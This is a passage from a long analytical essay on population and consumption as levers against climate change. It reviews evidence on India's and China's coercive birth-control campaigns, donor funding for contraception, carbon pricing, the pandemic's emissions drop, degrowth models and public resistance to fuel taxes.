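The campaign probably did little to slow India's population growth. Singh and Vincent used a 1986–87 survey of about 54,000 households to compare the districts where sterilisations had risen most steeply with the rest, and found no sign that coercion had lowered births. Couples who already had two or more children before 1976 went on to have slightly more in the high-coercion districts, perhaps because they feared that the campaign would return. This pattern reversed when the researchers ranked districts by the share of couples sterilised, so the evidence for a backlash is weak. A rough calculation also suggests a small effect. If each of the roughly 8 million couples reached would otherwise have had one more child over the next ten years, the operations prevented about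 0.8 million births a year, or 3% to 4% of India's total.

The harm to public health was larger. Pelras and Renk compared children born after the Emergency with their older brothers and sisters. They counted sterilisations as excessive if they went beyond the number the central government had thought achievable. In states where half of sterilisations were excessive, younger children were 17% less likely to get any vaccine than in states where none were, and 34% less likely to get the triple vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. That amounts to about 6 million children without the triple vaccine. Mothers also gave birth in hospital less often. Comparing siblings removes most differences between families, which makes this the best evidence that coercion reduced trust in health services.

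It is less certain how long the distrust lasted. *Why is the Vaccination Rate Low in India?* (Sur, 2021) estimates that a typical state's excess sterilisations still lower the share of vaccines that young children complete by about 8 percentage points, from an average of 32%. A companion paper, *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use* (Sur, 2021), links the Emergency to families' choice to pay unqualified private practitioners when qualified public doctors are free. To isolate the effect of the sterilisations on vaccination, Sur used the distance from Delhi to each state capital, because Sanjay Gandhi's influence faded with distance. But several states near Delhi also have a long history of poverty and weak health services, which could produce the same pattern. Still, when polio broke out in northern India in 2002, some parents refused the vaccine because of a rumour that the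 drops would sterilise their children.

Singh and Vincent also found that murder rates in high-coercion districts rose by about 17% compared with other districts, and reported rapes by 33%. The rape figure may partly reflect better reporting, since the increase was concentrated in states with more police.

India kept its targets until 1996, but sterilisation shifted from men to women. Vasectomies made up 74% of sterilisations before the Emergency, whereas female sterilisation is now the country's most common form of contraception. Community health workers still receive a payment for each client they bring, according to *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a study of how these workers talk to families. In 2020 officials withdrew an order that threatened health workers' pay if they missed sterilisation targets, after critics compared it to the Emergency.

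### China's one-child policy

China's coercion was on a larger scale and, unlike India's, clearly lowered births. Most of the fall in fertility came before the one-child policy. In the early 1970s the government began the "later, longer, fewer" campaign, which required late marriage, gaps of at least four years between births, and no more than two children in cities or three in the countryside. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, describe local officials who kept records of women's menstrual cycles and harassed those with unauthorised pregnancies until they agreed to an abortion. Fertility fell from nearly 6 children per woman around 1970 to about 2.7 at the end of the decade.

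China's leadership still wanted a lower birth rate, mainly to speed up growth in income per person. A group led by the rocket scientist Song Jian supplied the scientific argument. Drawing on *The Limits to Growth* and similar Western work, they calculated that China's ideal population in about 2080 would be 700 million or less, which required close to one child per woman. The overshoot and collapse projected by the book's World3 model thus helped to justify the harsh one-child policy, although the book had proposed nothing like it.

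China's government launched the one-child policy in 1979–80. Urban parents who had a second child could be fined up to 70% of their monthly salary, lose their jobs or be refused a place for the child in a subsidised school. Officials lost promotions if their districts exceeded their birth quotas. In 1983 alone, Chinese doctors performed 14.4 million abortions, 20.7 million sterilisations and 17.8 million IUD insertions. After that peak, the government relaxed the rule in most rural areas to let couples whose first child was a girl have a second.

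Hongbin Li and Xinzheng Shi estimated the effect of China's one-child policy by comparing Han Chinese women with women from ethnic minorities, most of whom could have two or more children. By 1990 the policy had lowered a Han woman's chance of having a second child by about 11 percentage points, according to *Fertility Fell Sharply in China Recent Decades*, a summary of their results by Stanford's research centre on the Chinese economy. The overall chance fell by 28.7 points in the 1980s, so the policy explains about 38% of that fall. This estimate covers only second births in that decade, and at least 70% of the fall in fertility since 1970 came earlier.

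Chinese officials have long claimed that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births, and in 2014 *The Economist* ranked it among the actions that had done most to slow global warming. Whyte, Wang and Cai traced the number to a study that fitted a straight line to China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970 and extended it to 1998. This projected 28 births per 1,000 people in 1998, while China's actual rate was about 16. The average was 22 in sixteen countries that had started with similar rates but had no compulsory programme. Comparing China with those countries halves the policy's supposed effect for that year, even before allowing for China's faster economic growth.

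Coercion is wrong, but the Chinese evidence suggests that it can lower birth rates. Whyte, Wang and Cai think it played the main part in the decline of the 1970s. But Han and Liu (2023), in *Responsibility-Shifting through Delegation*, found that strict enforcement reduced parents' trust in local government before 1991, and their trust in neighbours after 1991, when officials paid people to inform on pregnant neighbours. They compared parents whose first child was a girl, who were more likely to want a second, with parents whose first child was a boy. They did not study trust in health services.

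### Cairo and the silence on population

Cases like India's shaped the United Nations' 1994 International Conference on Population and Development in Cairo, where 179 countries agreed on a Programme of Action based on individual rights rather than national population totals. Under the programme, couples and individuals have the right to decide how many children to have and when, and to get the information and means to do so. Governments may still aim to slow population growth, but they should not give family planning workers quotas of clients to recruit.

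Supporters thought they could still slow population growth. Steven Sinding, John Ross and Allan Rosenfield calculated in 1994 that in most developing countries with official birth targets, giving contraception to every woman who already wanted to avoid pregnancy would more than meet the target. Women's rights groups and population organisations could therefore back the same programme. The trials in Burkina Faso cast doubt on the calculation, since many women with an "unmet need" do not take up contraception even when it is free.

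Some writers think the Cairo agreement made population too awkward a subject for climate policy. Once governments had justified family planning as a right, counting the emissions it might prevent looked like a return to quotas. In 2007 Martha Campbell, a population researcher at Berkeley, listed the agreement among several causes of the silence about population, along with the attention given to AIDS and to consumption in rich countries. The silence also shows in what the poorest countries proposed in their plans for adapting to climate change. Clive Mutunga and Karen Hardee found in 2009 that 37 of 41 plans described rapid population growth as making the effects of climate change worse, but only six included family planning or slower growth as part of the response.

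Cairo cannot be the whole explanation, because governments had already signed the UN climate convention in 1992, and it deals with each country's emissions, not its births. Leaving population out also makes good practical sense, since lower birth rates save little carbon for decades. When the UN published its 2022 projections, John Wilmoth, the head of its population division, advised governments against trying to cut fertility. According to C-Fam, an American group that campaigns against abortion, he argued that this would have little effect because so much of the population is young. The UN's press release that day nevertheless praised investment in girls' schooling and family planning for slowing population growth.

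### Whom do population arguments blame?

The sharpest objection to discussing population as an environmental problem is that it shifts blame from rich polluters to poor, mostly non-white people. Aalayna Green of Cornell University and seven colleagues made this charge in a 2022 letter about an article in which Cafaro, Hansson and Götmark called for smaller populations to protect wildlife. They accused the article of continuing a tradition that encourages eugenics, and they blamed species loss on overconsumption, chiefly by former colonial powers. Cafaro's side reprinted the letter in The Overpopulation Project's *Is it wrong to explore the connections between overpopulation and biodiversity loss?*

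They supported this with an example. Country A has 10 million people who consume one unit each, and Country B has 5 million who consume two units each, so their totals are equal. If both gain 5 million people, A's total rises to 15 million units and B's to 20 million. The example shows that an extra person does more damage where people consume more. It does not support the conclusion that consumption "matters more than human population numbers", because consumption per person never changes and population causes all the growth in both countries.

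In the discussion below the letter, Cafaro replied that it attacked the authors personally and engaged with their evidence "little if at all". He has a point about extermination, which the letter mentions but the article does not propose. The article calls for contraception and for promoting small families, in rich countries as well as poor ones. He also blamed "30 years of near silence on population issues" for holding back conservation.

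Green and colleagues' historical argument is stronger. Western charities and aid agencies encouraged the population programmes of the 1960s and 1970s, and the World Bank gave India $66 million for its programme between 1972 and 1980. Singh and Vincent found that coercion during the Emergency was harsher in districts with lower literacy and somewhat larger populations of Scheduled Castes (castes that Hindu society once treated as untouchable). It also doesn't help that Cafaro, in the same discussion, recommended the work of Garrett Hardin, who argued in 1968 that people must give up the freedom to have as many children as they like.

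The charge is therefore unfair as a description of voluntary family planning but reasonable as a warning about donors' motives. A donor who pays for contraception in Niger to protect the climate, rather than because women there want it, is asking some of the world's lowest emitters to help solve a problem that others caused.

### American aid rules and the cuts of 2025

Money for contraception depends heavily on American politics. Since 1984, Republican presidents have imposed the Mexico City policy and Democrats have lifted it. Under the policy, a foreign organisation that receives American family planning money may not provide or promote abortion as a method of family planning, even with money from elsewhere. For example, a Kenyan clinic network that uses Swedish money to refer women for abortions must stop or lose its American funds, including those for contraceptives.

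The Mexico City policy, which denies American family planning money to foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion, can backfire. Nina Brooks, Eran Bendavid and Grant Miller compared 26 African countries and found that while the policy applied under George W. Bush, contraceptive use fell by about 14% and abortions rose by about 40% in the countries most dependent on that money, relative to the others.

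The Trump administration greatly widened the rules in January 2026, and the changes took effect on 26 February (Council on Foundations, *Mexico City Policy*). The rules now cover most non-military foreign aid and apply, with varying strictness, to American charities and international organisations as well as foreign ones. They also ban promoting "gender ideology" and "discriminatory equity ideology". KFF, an American health research group, estimates in *The Mexico City Policy* (2017, updated 2026) that they affect up to $39.8 billion of aid, compared with $7.3 billion in Trump's first term. Supporters such as C-Fam argue in *Trump Ends All Foreign Abortion Gender Spending* that earlier versions left loopholes for humanitarian programmes, American charities and the United Nations.

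By then the administration had already cut most of the money for contraception. The United States had been providing about $600 million a year, or 41% of what donor governments spent on family planning, according to Devex's *Family planning faces 'funding emergency' as top donors cut aid budgets* (2025). Four other governments provided most of the rest, and their budgets are shrinking too. In July 2025 the United States announced that it would destroy about $9.7 million worth of contraceptives in a Belgian warehouse, many of them meant for African countries.

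The Guttmacher Institute, which researches reproductive health and supports abortion rights, has estimated that the American money served 47 million women and couples each year and prevented 17.1 million unintended pregnancies and 7.6 million unplanned births (Reproductive Health Supplies Coalition, *The Financial State of Affairs*, 2025). These figures come from a model, not from observed shortages or births. They would imply a cost of about $79 per birth avoided, well below the $139 that Glennerster and colleagues estimated for Burkina Faso's national radio campaign. The true loss without the money is probably smaller, because some women will buy contraceptives themselves, as most did in the voucher trial, and some of the unplanned births would only have been delayed.

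The United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA), the largest international agency in this field, has lost American money too. A 1985 law, the Kemp-Kasten amendment, bars aid to any organisation that the president decides supports coercive abortion or involuntary sterilisation. Every Republican president since has used it or similar grounds to cut UNFPA's funds because of its work in China, and the Trump administration invoked it again in 2025. UNFPA calls the allegations "unfounded" (Global Issues, *UNFPA calls on US to reconsider ban on future funding*, 2025), and an American government team that visited China in 2002 found no evidence that the agency had knowingly supported coercion. Women in Africa and Afghanistan therefore still lose funding for voluntary contraception because of the one-child policy, five years after China abolished its birth limits.

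UNFPA received $1.427 billion in 2025, 14% less than in 2024 (*Report on the structured funding dialogue, 2025-2026*, UNFPA, 2026). Core funding, which the agency can spend where it chooses, fell from $379 million to $340 million, and the number of core donors fell from 90 to 81. Humanitarian funding fell the most. By June 2026, donors had supplied only 23% of the $1 billion UNFPA requested for emergencies that year (Ligaiula, 2026). But contributions to its fund for contraceptive supplies grew in 2025, so other donors replaced some of the lost money.

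Full funding would not make UNFPA a population-control agency. It spent $1.23 billion on programmes in 2025, about 37% of it on reducing unmet need for family planning and the rest on reducing maternal deaths, violence against women and harmful practices. Its plan for 2026–2029 adds help for countries preparing for population shifts (UNFPA's *2025 Annual Report*, 2026), which for many means ageing and decline.

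### Governments that want more births

Governments disagree on whether to raise or lower birth rates. In a 2016 United Nations survey of 192 countries, which Kolk and colleagues describe, 42% wanted to lower fertility, 28% wanted to raise it, 15% wanted to keep it level and 15% had no official policy. In Africa 83% wanted to lower it, while in Europe none did and 66% wanted to raise it. In its next count, published in 2021, the UN found that 69 of 197 governments were trying to lower fertility, 55 were trying to raise it, 19 were trying to maintain it and 54 had no policy. The share trying to lower it had dropped to 35%.

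Several governments have since done more to encourage births. China allowed three children in 2021, began paying parents 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three in 2025, and started charging value-added tax on condoms in January 2026. Iran, which once ran one of the world's most successful voluntary family planning programmes, passed a law in 2021 that ended free contraception in public clinics. In 2024, the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh repealed a rule that barred people with more than two children from standing in local elections, and its chief minister now urges families to have more children.

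Most of these policies do not directly conflict with Africa's, since almost every government that wants more births has fertility below two children per woman, and every one that wants fewer has fertility above two. Cash payments will also not raise births by much. Iran's approach worries advocates of reproductive rights more, because it takes away contraception that women want. The disagreement also makes a joint policy unlikely. Countries treat population size as a national matter, and no treaty or international organisation has a mandate over it. There is also no figure for births equivalent to the carbon budget, whose shares climate negotiators can argue over.

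### Schools, clinics and jobs

Girls' schooling, child health care and paid work for women attract much less suspicion than contraception, because people want them for their own sake. Each faces different obstacles.

The obstacle to expanding schooling is mostly money. The World Bank and UNESCO estimate that low-income countries spend about $55 a year on education for each school-age child, while rich countries spend more than $8,000. Ghana made senior high school free in 2017, extending nationwide roughly what the scholarship trial had offered a few hundred pupils. So many enrolled that schools had to teach them in alternating shifts. Outright bans are rarer but much harder to get around. The Taliban have kept Afghan girls out of secondary school since 2021, affecting about 2.2 million by 2025, according to UNESCO. Until late 2021, Tanzania expelled pregnant pupils from state schools and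 did not let them return.

Early marriage ends many girls' education, and laws against it can meet strong resistance. Mali's parliament voted in 2009 to raise the minimum age of marriage for girls to 18. After Islamic organisations led mass protests, the president sent the law back, and the version passed in 2011 set the age at 16.

Child health care is short of money and faces distrust caused by coercion. Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, sought $11.9 billion for 2026–2030 and had raised a little over $9 billion by mid-2025, when the United States said it would stop contributing. Governments can also lose trust through actions unrelated to population policy. After the CIA ran a fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan to find Osama bin Laden, the Taliban used it in their propaganda, and fewer parents had their children vaccinated.

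Laws are one obstacle to women's employment. In 2022 the World Bank counted 86 countries that barred women from some kinds of work and 95 that did not guarantee equal pay for equal work. Employers also reject or dismiss women who are pregnant or might become pregnant, which pushes women to choose between work and children but also discourages families from investing in their daughters' careers. Repealing discriminatory laws costs a government little, but it does not create employers. In Africa, the garment factories that hire young women sell largely to foreign buyers, so decisions made abroad can close them. Lesotho's factories laid off workers in 2025 after the United States announced a 50% tariff on the country's goods, which it later cut to 15%.

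## Can policy lower consumption, and what stands in the way?

Governments can try to cut total consumption, shift spending from damaging goods to cleaner ones, or cut consumption only among the rich. These policies tend to meet opposition sooner than funding for family planning does, because drivers notice a rise in petrol prices within a week, while few people notice a falling birth rate for years.

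Almost every policy now in use shifts spending from some goods and services to others. If a carbon tax costs a household €500 a year and the government sends €500 back, the household can still spend as much as before. But petrol is now more expensive relative to everything else, so the household buys less petrol and perhaps more restaurant meals. If the government keeps the money, it usually spends it on things like roads or nurses' pay. Total consumption falls only if people earn less, or if they save more and nobody borrows and spends their savings.

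### Carbon prices

Sweden began taxing carbon dioxide in 1991 at $30 a tonne and had raised the rate to $132 by 2017, then the highest in the world. In *Cars, carbon taxes and CO2 emissions*, Andersson (2017) estimated the tax's effect on transport emissions by comparing Sweden with a "synthetic Sweden", a weighted mix of rich countries that had no carbon tax and whose transport emissions had tracked Sweden's before 1990. From 1990 to 2005, Sweden's transport emissions were on average 10.9% lower than the synthetic ones. Some of that reduction came from value-added tax, which Sweden extended to fuel in 1990, and Andersson attributed 6.3% to the carbon tax alone. Transport produces a little under 40% of Sweden's carbon dioxide, so the carbon tax's effect on transport amounts to about 2.5% of the national total.

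Drivers cut their petrol use about three times as much in response to the carbon tax as to an equal rise in the underlying price. One likely reason is that people expect taxes to last, while oil prices go up and down. According to the American Economic Association, Andersson found no credible link between the tax and slower economic growth. The emissions comparison cannot show how much of the fall came from less driving and how much from switching to diesel cars, which go further on a litre.

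Other carbon prices have had effects of similar size. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) pooled 80 evaluations of 21 carbon taxes and trading schemes. On average, a carbon price lowered the emissions it covered by 10.4% compared with what they would otherwise have been, or by 6.8% after a correction for the tendency to publish only clear-cut results. The estimate was 13.1% for China's pilot schemes, 7.3% for the European trading system and 5.4% for British Columbia's tax. The European system covers about 38% of its member countries' emissions, which implies a cut of a little under 3% in their total.

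These estimates describe a one-time drop in emissions in the early years of a scheme, not a continuing annual decline. Differences in price did not explain why some schemes worked better than others, and only nine studies had measured how emissions respond as a carbon price rises. Nobody can therefore predict with much confidence how a price five times higher would affect emissions.

The newest overview, *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (Fernández Salguero, 2025), draws on 21 earlier reviews. It rates the evidence that carbon prices cut emissions as moderately certain, because carbon taxes are not assigned to countries at random. It rates the evidence that voluntary carbon offsets mostly fail as more certain. In one large analysis it cites, fewer than 16% of the credits corresponded to real cuts. A traveller who pays to offset a tonne of emissions from a flight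 has therefore probably avoided less than a sixth of a tonne.

Much of the effect of carbon prices comes from cleaner production. The European carbon market mainly covers power stations and heavy industry, which can change fuels or equipment without selling less. Jonathan Colmer and three colleagues compared French manufacturers inside the system with similar firms outside it and found that those inside cut emissions by 14% to 16% with no detectable fall in output. The result is encouraging for supporters of green growth, but it doesn't show that a carbon price makes people consume less.

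### Meat, flights and cars

No country has yet taxed meat based on its emissions for long enough to evaluate the effect. The closest precedent is Denmark's tax on saturated fat, which raised the price of butter, cream and fatty meat from October 2011. Sinne Smed and colleagues estimated that it cut people's intake of saturated fat by about 4%. Shops and food companies objected, some Danes bought their butter in Germany, and the government abolished the tax after fifteen months. From 2030 Denmark will charge farmers for the methane from their animals.

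Canteens have had larger effects without charging diners more. Emma Garnett and colleagues studied more than 94,000 meals sold in Cambridge college cafeterias. When the share of vegetarian dishes on the menu doubled from a quarter to a half, vegetarian meals' share of sales rose by 8 to 15 percentage points, and total sales hardly changed. Diners ate less meat in the cafeterias, but the study could not show what they ate at home.

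Taxes on flights can send passengers to airports in other countries. The Netherlands introduced a ticket tax of €11 to €45 in July 2008 and dropped it a year later. Dutch government researchers estimated that Schiphol, the main airport, lost close to two million passengers because of the tax, and that about half of them flew from airports across the border. Since 2023, France has banned domestic flights where a train makes the journey in under two and a half hours, but the conditions were so narrow that the ban initially covered only three routes from one Paris airport.

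Charges on driving reduce traffic more where drivers can't avoid them. In 2006 Stockholm tested a charge for driving into or out of the city centre, and traffic across the boundary fell by about 20%. Most of that traffic returned when the trial ended, and traffic fell again when the charge became permanent in 2007. Because traffic changed each time the charge did, Stockholm is one of the clearest cases of a policy reducing a form of consumption.

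Policies that make clean cars cheaper can raise the total number of cars. In 2008 France began paying buyers of low-emission cars and charging buyers of high-emission ones. Xavier D'Haultfœuille, Pauline Givord and Xavier Boutin found that many buyers switched to cleaner models, but the scheme increased emissions because cheaper small cars also led to more sales and driving. This has been less of a problem with Norway's tax breaks for electric cars, because almost all of the country's electricity comes from hydropower. In 2025, a record year for car sales in Norway, about 96% of new cars sold were electric.

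### Cutting consumption only among the rich

Few governments have tried to cut consumption only among the rich. In 1991 the United States put a 10% tax on the part of the price above a threshold for yachts, private planes, furs, jewellery and expensive cars. Boatbuilders laid off workers, but the country was also in recession, so the tax's effect is hard to isolate. Congress repealed most of the tax in 1993. France now charges private-jet passengers a tax of up to €2,100 each, which is small compared with the cost of chartering a jet.

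Income and wealth taxes may not lower emissions if the government gives the money to the poor, because they will spend it, and a larger share of their extra spending goes on fuel and heating than that of the rich. Lutz Sager estimated that making household incomes in the United States completely equal would raise emissions from household consumption by about 2%. Bringing the top tenth of emitters down to the level of the next 40% would therefore cut emissions by 36% only if nobody else spent the money they stopped spending. A tax on the rich lowers emissions more reliably if it falls on particular goods, such as flights, or if it pays for clean energy.

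### The pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic caused the only recent large fall in worldwide consumption. In 2020, world output fell by about 3% and the number of airline passengers by about 60%. The International Labour Organization estimated that people worked 8.8% fewer hours, the equivalent of losing 255 million full-time jobs. In early April 2020, with much of the world under lockdown, daily carbon dioxide emissions were 17% below their 2019 average, and road and other surface transport accounted for nearly half of the drop.

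Over the whole year, fossil emissions fell by only 5.7%. Power stations kept running, people heated and cooled their homes all day, and factories reopened within weeks. Emissions per unit of output fell by about 2.8%, close to the usual yearly rate, so about half of the drop would probably have happened even if behaviour and output had not changed. The total drop of roughly 2 billion tonnes avoided about 0.001°C of warming.

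By December 2020, monthly emissions from energy were already above those of December 2019, and emissions in 2025 were 5% above the 2019 level, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). Staying at home during the pandemic had not changed what people drove, how they heated their homes or which power stations supplied them.

The pandemic is a fair guide to how much lower consumption could cut emissions. Even a sudden stop in travel and a worldwide recession cut them by less than 6%, and only for a year. Advocates of degrowth object that a lockdown is not a planned reduction. They are right that it shows little about how a planned reduction would affect welfare, because governments closed schools and theatres, which do little environmental harm, along with airports, which do a lot.

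### The cut in consumption that a climate path would need

The United Nations Environment Programme set out two emissions paths in an October 2026 summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The first gives a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.9°C, and requires greenhouse gas emissions to fall by 24% between 2025 and 2035, or 2.7% a year. The second lets warming peak at 1.7–1.8°C and then brings it back to 1.5°C by 2100. This requires emissions to fall by 45% by 2035, which the programme puts at 5.7% a year, and people must also remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century. By the Global Carbon Project's count, a year of removal by methods other than planting trees offsets less than half an hour of fossil emissions.

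If emissions must fall by a fraction $m$ each year and emissions per unit of output fall by $i$, world output can change each year by

$$y = \frac{1-m}{1-i} - 1$$

Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that greenhouse gas emissions have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. Output grew by about 3% a year over the same period, so emissions per unit of output fell by about 2.1% a year (the intensity trend $i$). That is somewhat slower than the fall for carbon dioxide alone, because methane and nitrous oxide are harder to cut.

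| Yearly fall in emissions per unit of output | Output change allowed, 1.9°C path | Output change allowed, return to 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% (recent trend) | −0.6% a year | −3.6% a year |
| 4% | +1.3% | −1.8% |
| 6% | +3.5% | +0.3% |

If the recent trend continued, the 1.9°C path would require world output to shrink by 0.6% a year, or about 1.4% per person, since the population is still growing. The path back to 1.5°C would require output to shrink by 3.6% a year for ten years, slightly more each year than it shrank in 2020. The world economy would then be 31% smaller in 2035. Consumption would have to fall somewhat faster than output if countries were to keep building wind farms and power lines.

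The table also shows that each extra percentage point of improvement in intensity allows about one more point of growth. There are signs that improvement is speeding up, as energy use per unit of GDP fell by nearly 2% in 2025, after falling by 1.3% a year from 2019 to 2024 (IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*). Lower consumption alone could not plausibly meet the stricter path, but holding world output constant while technology kept improving at its present pace would nearly meet the looser one.

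### Post-growth proposals

"Post-growth" is a broad term for plans for an economy that meets people's needs without relying on rising GDP. Its advocates usually want shorter working hours, minimum and maximum incomes, and more free public services.

Shorter working hours keep people in work when output stops growing, and they lower consumption if pay falls too. Jonas Nässén and Jörgen Larsson estimated from Swedish household data that people who work 1% less cause about 0.8% less greenhouse gas emissions, almost entirely because they earn and spend less. Recent trials of a four-day week mostly kept pay unchanged, so they are evidence about stress and productivity but not about consumption.

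A floor on incomes might be a basic income or a guaranteed job, and a ceiling might be a very high top rate of tax or a limit on the ratio of the highest to the lowest pay. Public services would reduce the energy needed to provide the floor, because a bus or a shared clinic uses less energy per person than private alternatives. In 2021 Jefim Vogel and colleagues compared 106 countries and found that those with better public services met people's needs with less energy. The countries also differ in many other ways, so better services may not be the cause.

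Several economists have tested such plans in models of national economies. In *Managing Without Growth* (2008), the Canadian economist Peter Victor first switched off the sources of growth in a model of Canada, and unemployment and debt soared. He then phased growth out over about two decades, cut working hours by about 15%, spent more on fighting poverty and taxed carbon. In that version, unemployment, poverty and the ratio of government debt to GDP all fell. Greenhouse gas emissions in 2035 were about 30% below their 2005 level, a decline of only 1.2% a year.

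In 2020 Simone D'Alessandro and colleagues compared three programmes for France up to 2050. In their model, green growth cut emissions substantially but raised unemployment and inequality. Adding a job guarantee and shorter working hours eased both problems but increased the government deficit. The third programme also cut consumption and exports, which reduced emissions and inequality further, but the deficit grew again despite a wealth tax.

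These models show that an economy without growth need not have mass unemployment, but they are much less informative about whether a real country could achieve this. Each model covers only one country. Critics most doubt the models' usual assumptions that investors will not move their money abroad, that firms will accept lower profits, and that voters will keep electing governments that continue the plan.

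The wider literature on degrowth has less evidence behind it. In 2024 Ivan Savin and Jeroen van den Bergh reviewed 561 studies and classed almost 90% of them as opinion rather than analysis. Few used data, fewer used formal models, and the best studies of public support concluded that degrowth was politically infeasible. Advocates answered that the field is young and has since progressed. A 2025 review by Giorgos Kallis, Jason Hickel and colleagues in *The Lancet Planetary Health* described a growing set of models and proposals, but listed the politics of the transition among the open questions.

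### Debts and pensions

Economic growth makes past commitments, such as public debt, easier to meet. A government that owes a year's GDP, pays 2% interest after inflation and covers its other spending from taxes will see its debt stay at 100% of GDP if the economy also grows by 2% a year. If the economy shrinks by 3% a year instead, the debt reaches about 105% of GDP after one year and 165% after ten, although the government has borrowed only to pay interest.

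Interest on debt does not necessarily force an economy to grow. In 2015 Tim Jackson and Peter Victor built a model in which an economy of constant size stayed stable with interest-bearing debt, provided that lenders spent what they earned. But a shrinking economy is much harder to manage than one of constant size, and governments took on their current debts under budgets that assumed growth.

Pensions are harder still. In a system where today's workers pay for today's pensioners, the contribution rate is

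$$c = \frac{\text{average pension}}{\text{average wage}} \times \frac{\text{pensioners}}{\text{workers}}$$

If pensions are 40% of wages and there are two workers per pensioner, workers pay 20% of their wages to fund them. If wages then fall by 3% a year for ten years while pensions keep their purchasing power, the rate rises to 27%. If falling birth rates have meanwhile left only 1.5 workers per pensioner, it rises to 36%. So if a country cuts consumption while its population ages, both changes make pensions harder to fund. Governments could reduce pensions or tax wealth to pay for them, but older people vote in large numbers, and wealth taxes raise less as asset prices fall.

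### Revolts against fuel taxes in France and Canada

France introduced a carbon tax on fuel in 2014 at €7 a tonne of CO2, had raised it to €44.60 by 2018, and planned to raise it to about €86 by 2022. Diesel prices rose steeply in 2018, mostly because crude oil had become more expensive, and on 17 November about 280,000 people in yellow safety vests blocked roads across the country. The government had recently replaced its wealth tax with a much narrower one, and it was putting most of the carbon revenue into the general budget. Within three weeks of the first protests, it cancelled the next carbon tax increase.

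Soon afterwards, Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre asked about 3,000 French people whether they would accept a carbon tax that returned all its revenue in equal payments. About 70% rejected it, though it would have left most households better off. Respondents overestimated their losses, thought the tax would hurt the poor most, and did not believe it would reduce pollution.

President Macron then asked 150 randomly chosen citizens to propose ways to cut emissions fairly. The Citizens' Convention for Climate met from October 2019 to June 2020 and produced 149 proposals, none of them for a higher carbon tax. It voted for a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h, which Macron rejected. It also voted to ban domestic flights where the train takes under four hours, but parliament lowered that threshold to two and a half hours. Members voted down a 28-hour working week, a typical post-growth measure. They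 later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

Climate assemblies are more willing to restrict consumption than governments are. Jonas Lage and colleagues found that about 39% of the recommendations from climate assemblies in ten European countries aimed to reduce consumption, compared with about 8% of the measures in national climate plans. However, assembly members spend several weekends with experts, so their views may differ from those of most voters.

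Canada tried to avoid the French mistakes by charging for the carbon in fuel from 2019 and returning about 90% of the proceeds to households. A family of four in Ontario received C$1,120 in 2024–25. Most households got back more than they paid directly, but they paid at the pump every week and received the rebate only four times a year, and many did not know what it was for. In 2023 the federal government also exempted heating oil, which mainly benefited the Atlantic provinces and made the system look negotiable.

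Canada's Conservative opposition campaigned to "axe the tax", and in March 2025 the new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, ended the consumer carbon charge just after taking office, with effect from 1 April. British Columbia scrapped its own carbon tax, the oldest in North America, on the same day. Canada kept its carbon price for large industrial firms. The Canadian Climate Institute had estimated that the consumer charge would deliver only 8% to 14% of the emissions cuts expected by 2030, and that the industrial price would deliver considerably more.

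In both countries, people turned against the part of climate policy whose cost they could see on a receipt. The European Union has since agreed to delay its new carbon price on petrol and home heating from 2027 to 2028.

### What people say they would accept, and how they vote

People support climate action in general far more than particular restrictions on consumption. In a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, published in 2024, Peter Andre and colleagues found that 69% would give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming, though respondents thought only 43% of their compatriots would. But the path back to 1.5°C would require more than four times as much from the average person every year, with each year's sacrifice added to the last.

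Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Adrien Fabre and colleagues surveyed more than 40,000 people in twenty countries about specific policies. Green infrastructure was the most popular. Carbon taxes with cash payments and bans on petrol cars had less support in rich countries, and taxes on beef had little. Support depended mainly on whether people thought a policy would work, be fair to the poor and leave their own household worse off. People found a carbon tax more acceptable when the revenue went to infrastructure or clean technology than when everyone received an equal cash payment.

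In practice, carbon rebates have changed opinion less than economists hoped. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues studied Canada and Switzerland, which both returned carbon revenue to the public, and found little sign that the payments had increased support. Many Canadians underestimated their rebate, and telling them the true amount did not make them more supportive. By contrast, support for Stockholm's congestion charge rose from about a third before the trial to around 70% a few years later, probably because drivers could see that the streets were emptier.

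Switzerland has held national votes on several of the measures that post-growth writers propose.

| Measure put to Swiss voters | Year | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the highest pay in a firm at 12 times the lowest | 2013 | 35% |
| A basic income for everyone | 2016 | 23% |
| Higher charges on fuel, and a tax on flights | 2021 | 48% |
| Net zero by 2050, with subsidies for clean heating and no new taxes | 2023 | 59% |
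| Bring the economy within planetary limits in ten years | 2025 | 30% |
| A 50% tax on very large inheritances, to pay for climate policy | 2025 | 22% |

Swiss voters reject most proposals from citizens' petitions, and four of these came from petitions, so the low figures partly reflect that habit. Even so, the only climate measure to pass paid people to change and took nothing away. In European surveys, about 60% of people say they would put the environment ahead of economic growth, but the question leaves out what they would lose.

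### Countries that want to consume more

More than 700 million people still have no electricity, and governments in poor countries expect to supply it. At the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, India and China got the final agreement to call for a "phase-down" of coal power instead of a "phase-out". Governments that raise fuel prices can face public anger, as France's did. When Ecuador ended its fuel subsidies in October 2019, protests forced it to restore them in less than two weeks.

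If poor countries grow, rich countries have to cut more. Low- and middle-income countries, including China, emit roughly two thirds of the world's greenhouse gases. If their output keeps growing by 4% a year and emissions per unit of output keep falling at the recent rate everywhere, output in rich countries would have to shrink by almost 10% a year at first to keep the world on the 1.9°C path. On the path back to 1.5°C, it would have to shrink by nearly 19%. No electorate would accept either, so growth in poorer countries makes cleaner technology there the more important lever.

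Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch asked people in Europe and the United States about a worldwide limit on emissions, with the revenue from selling permits shared equally among all the world's adults. This would raise incomes in poor countries and cost the average person in rich countries money. About three quarters of Europeans and just over half of Americans supported the plan after learning the cost. No government of a large rich country has proposed it.
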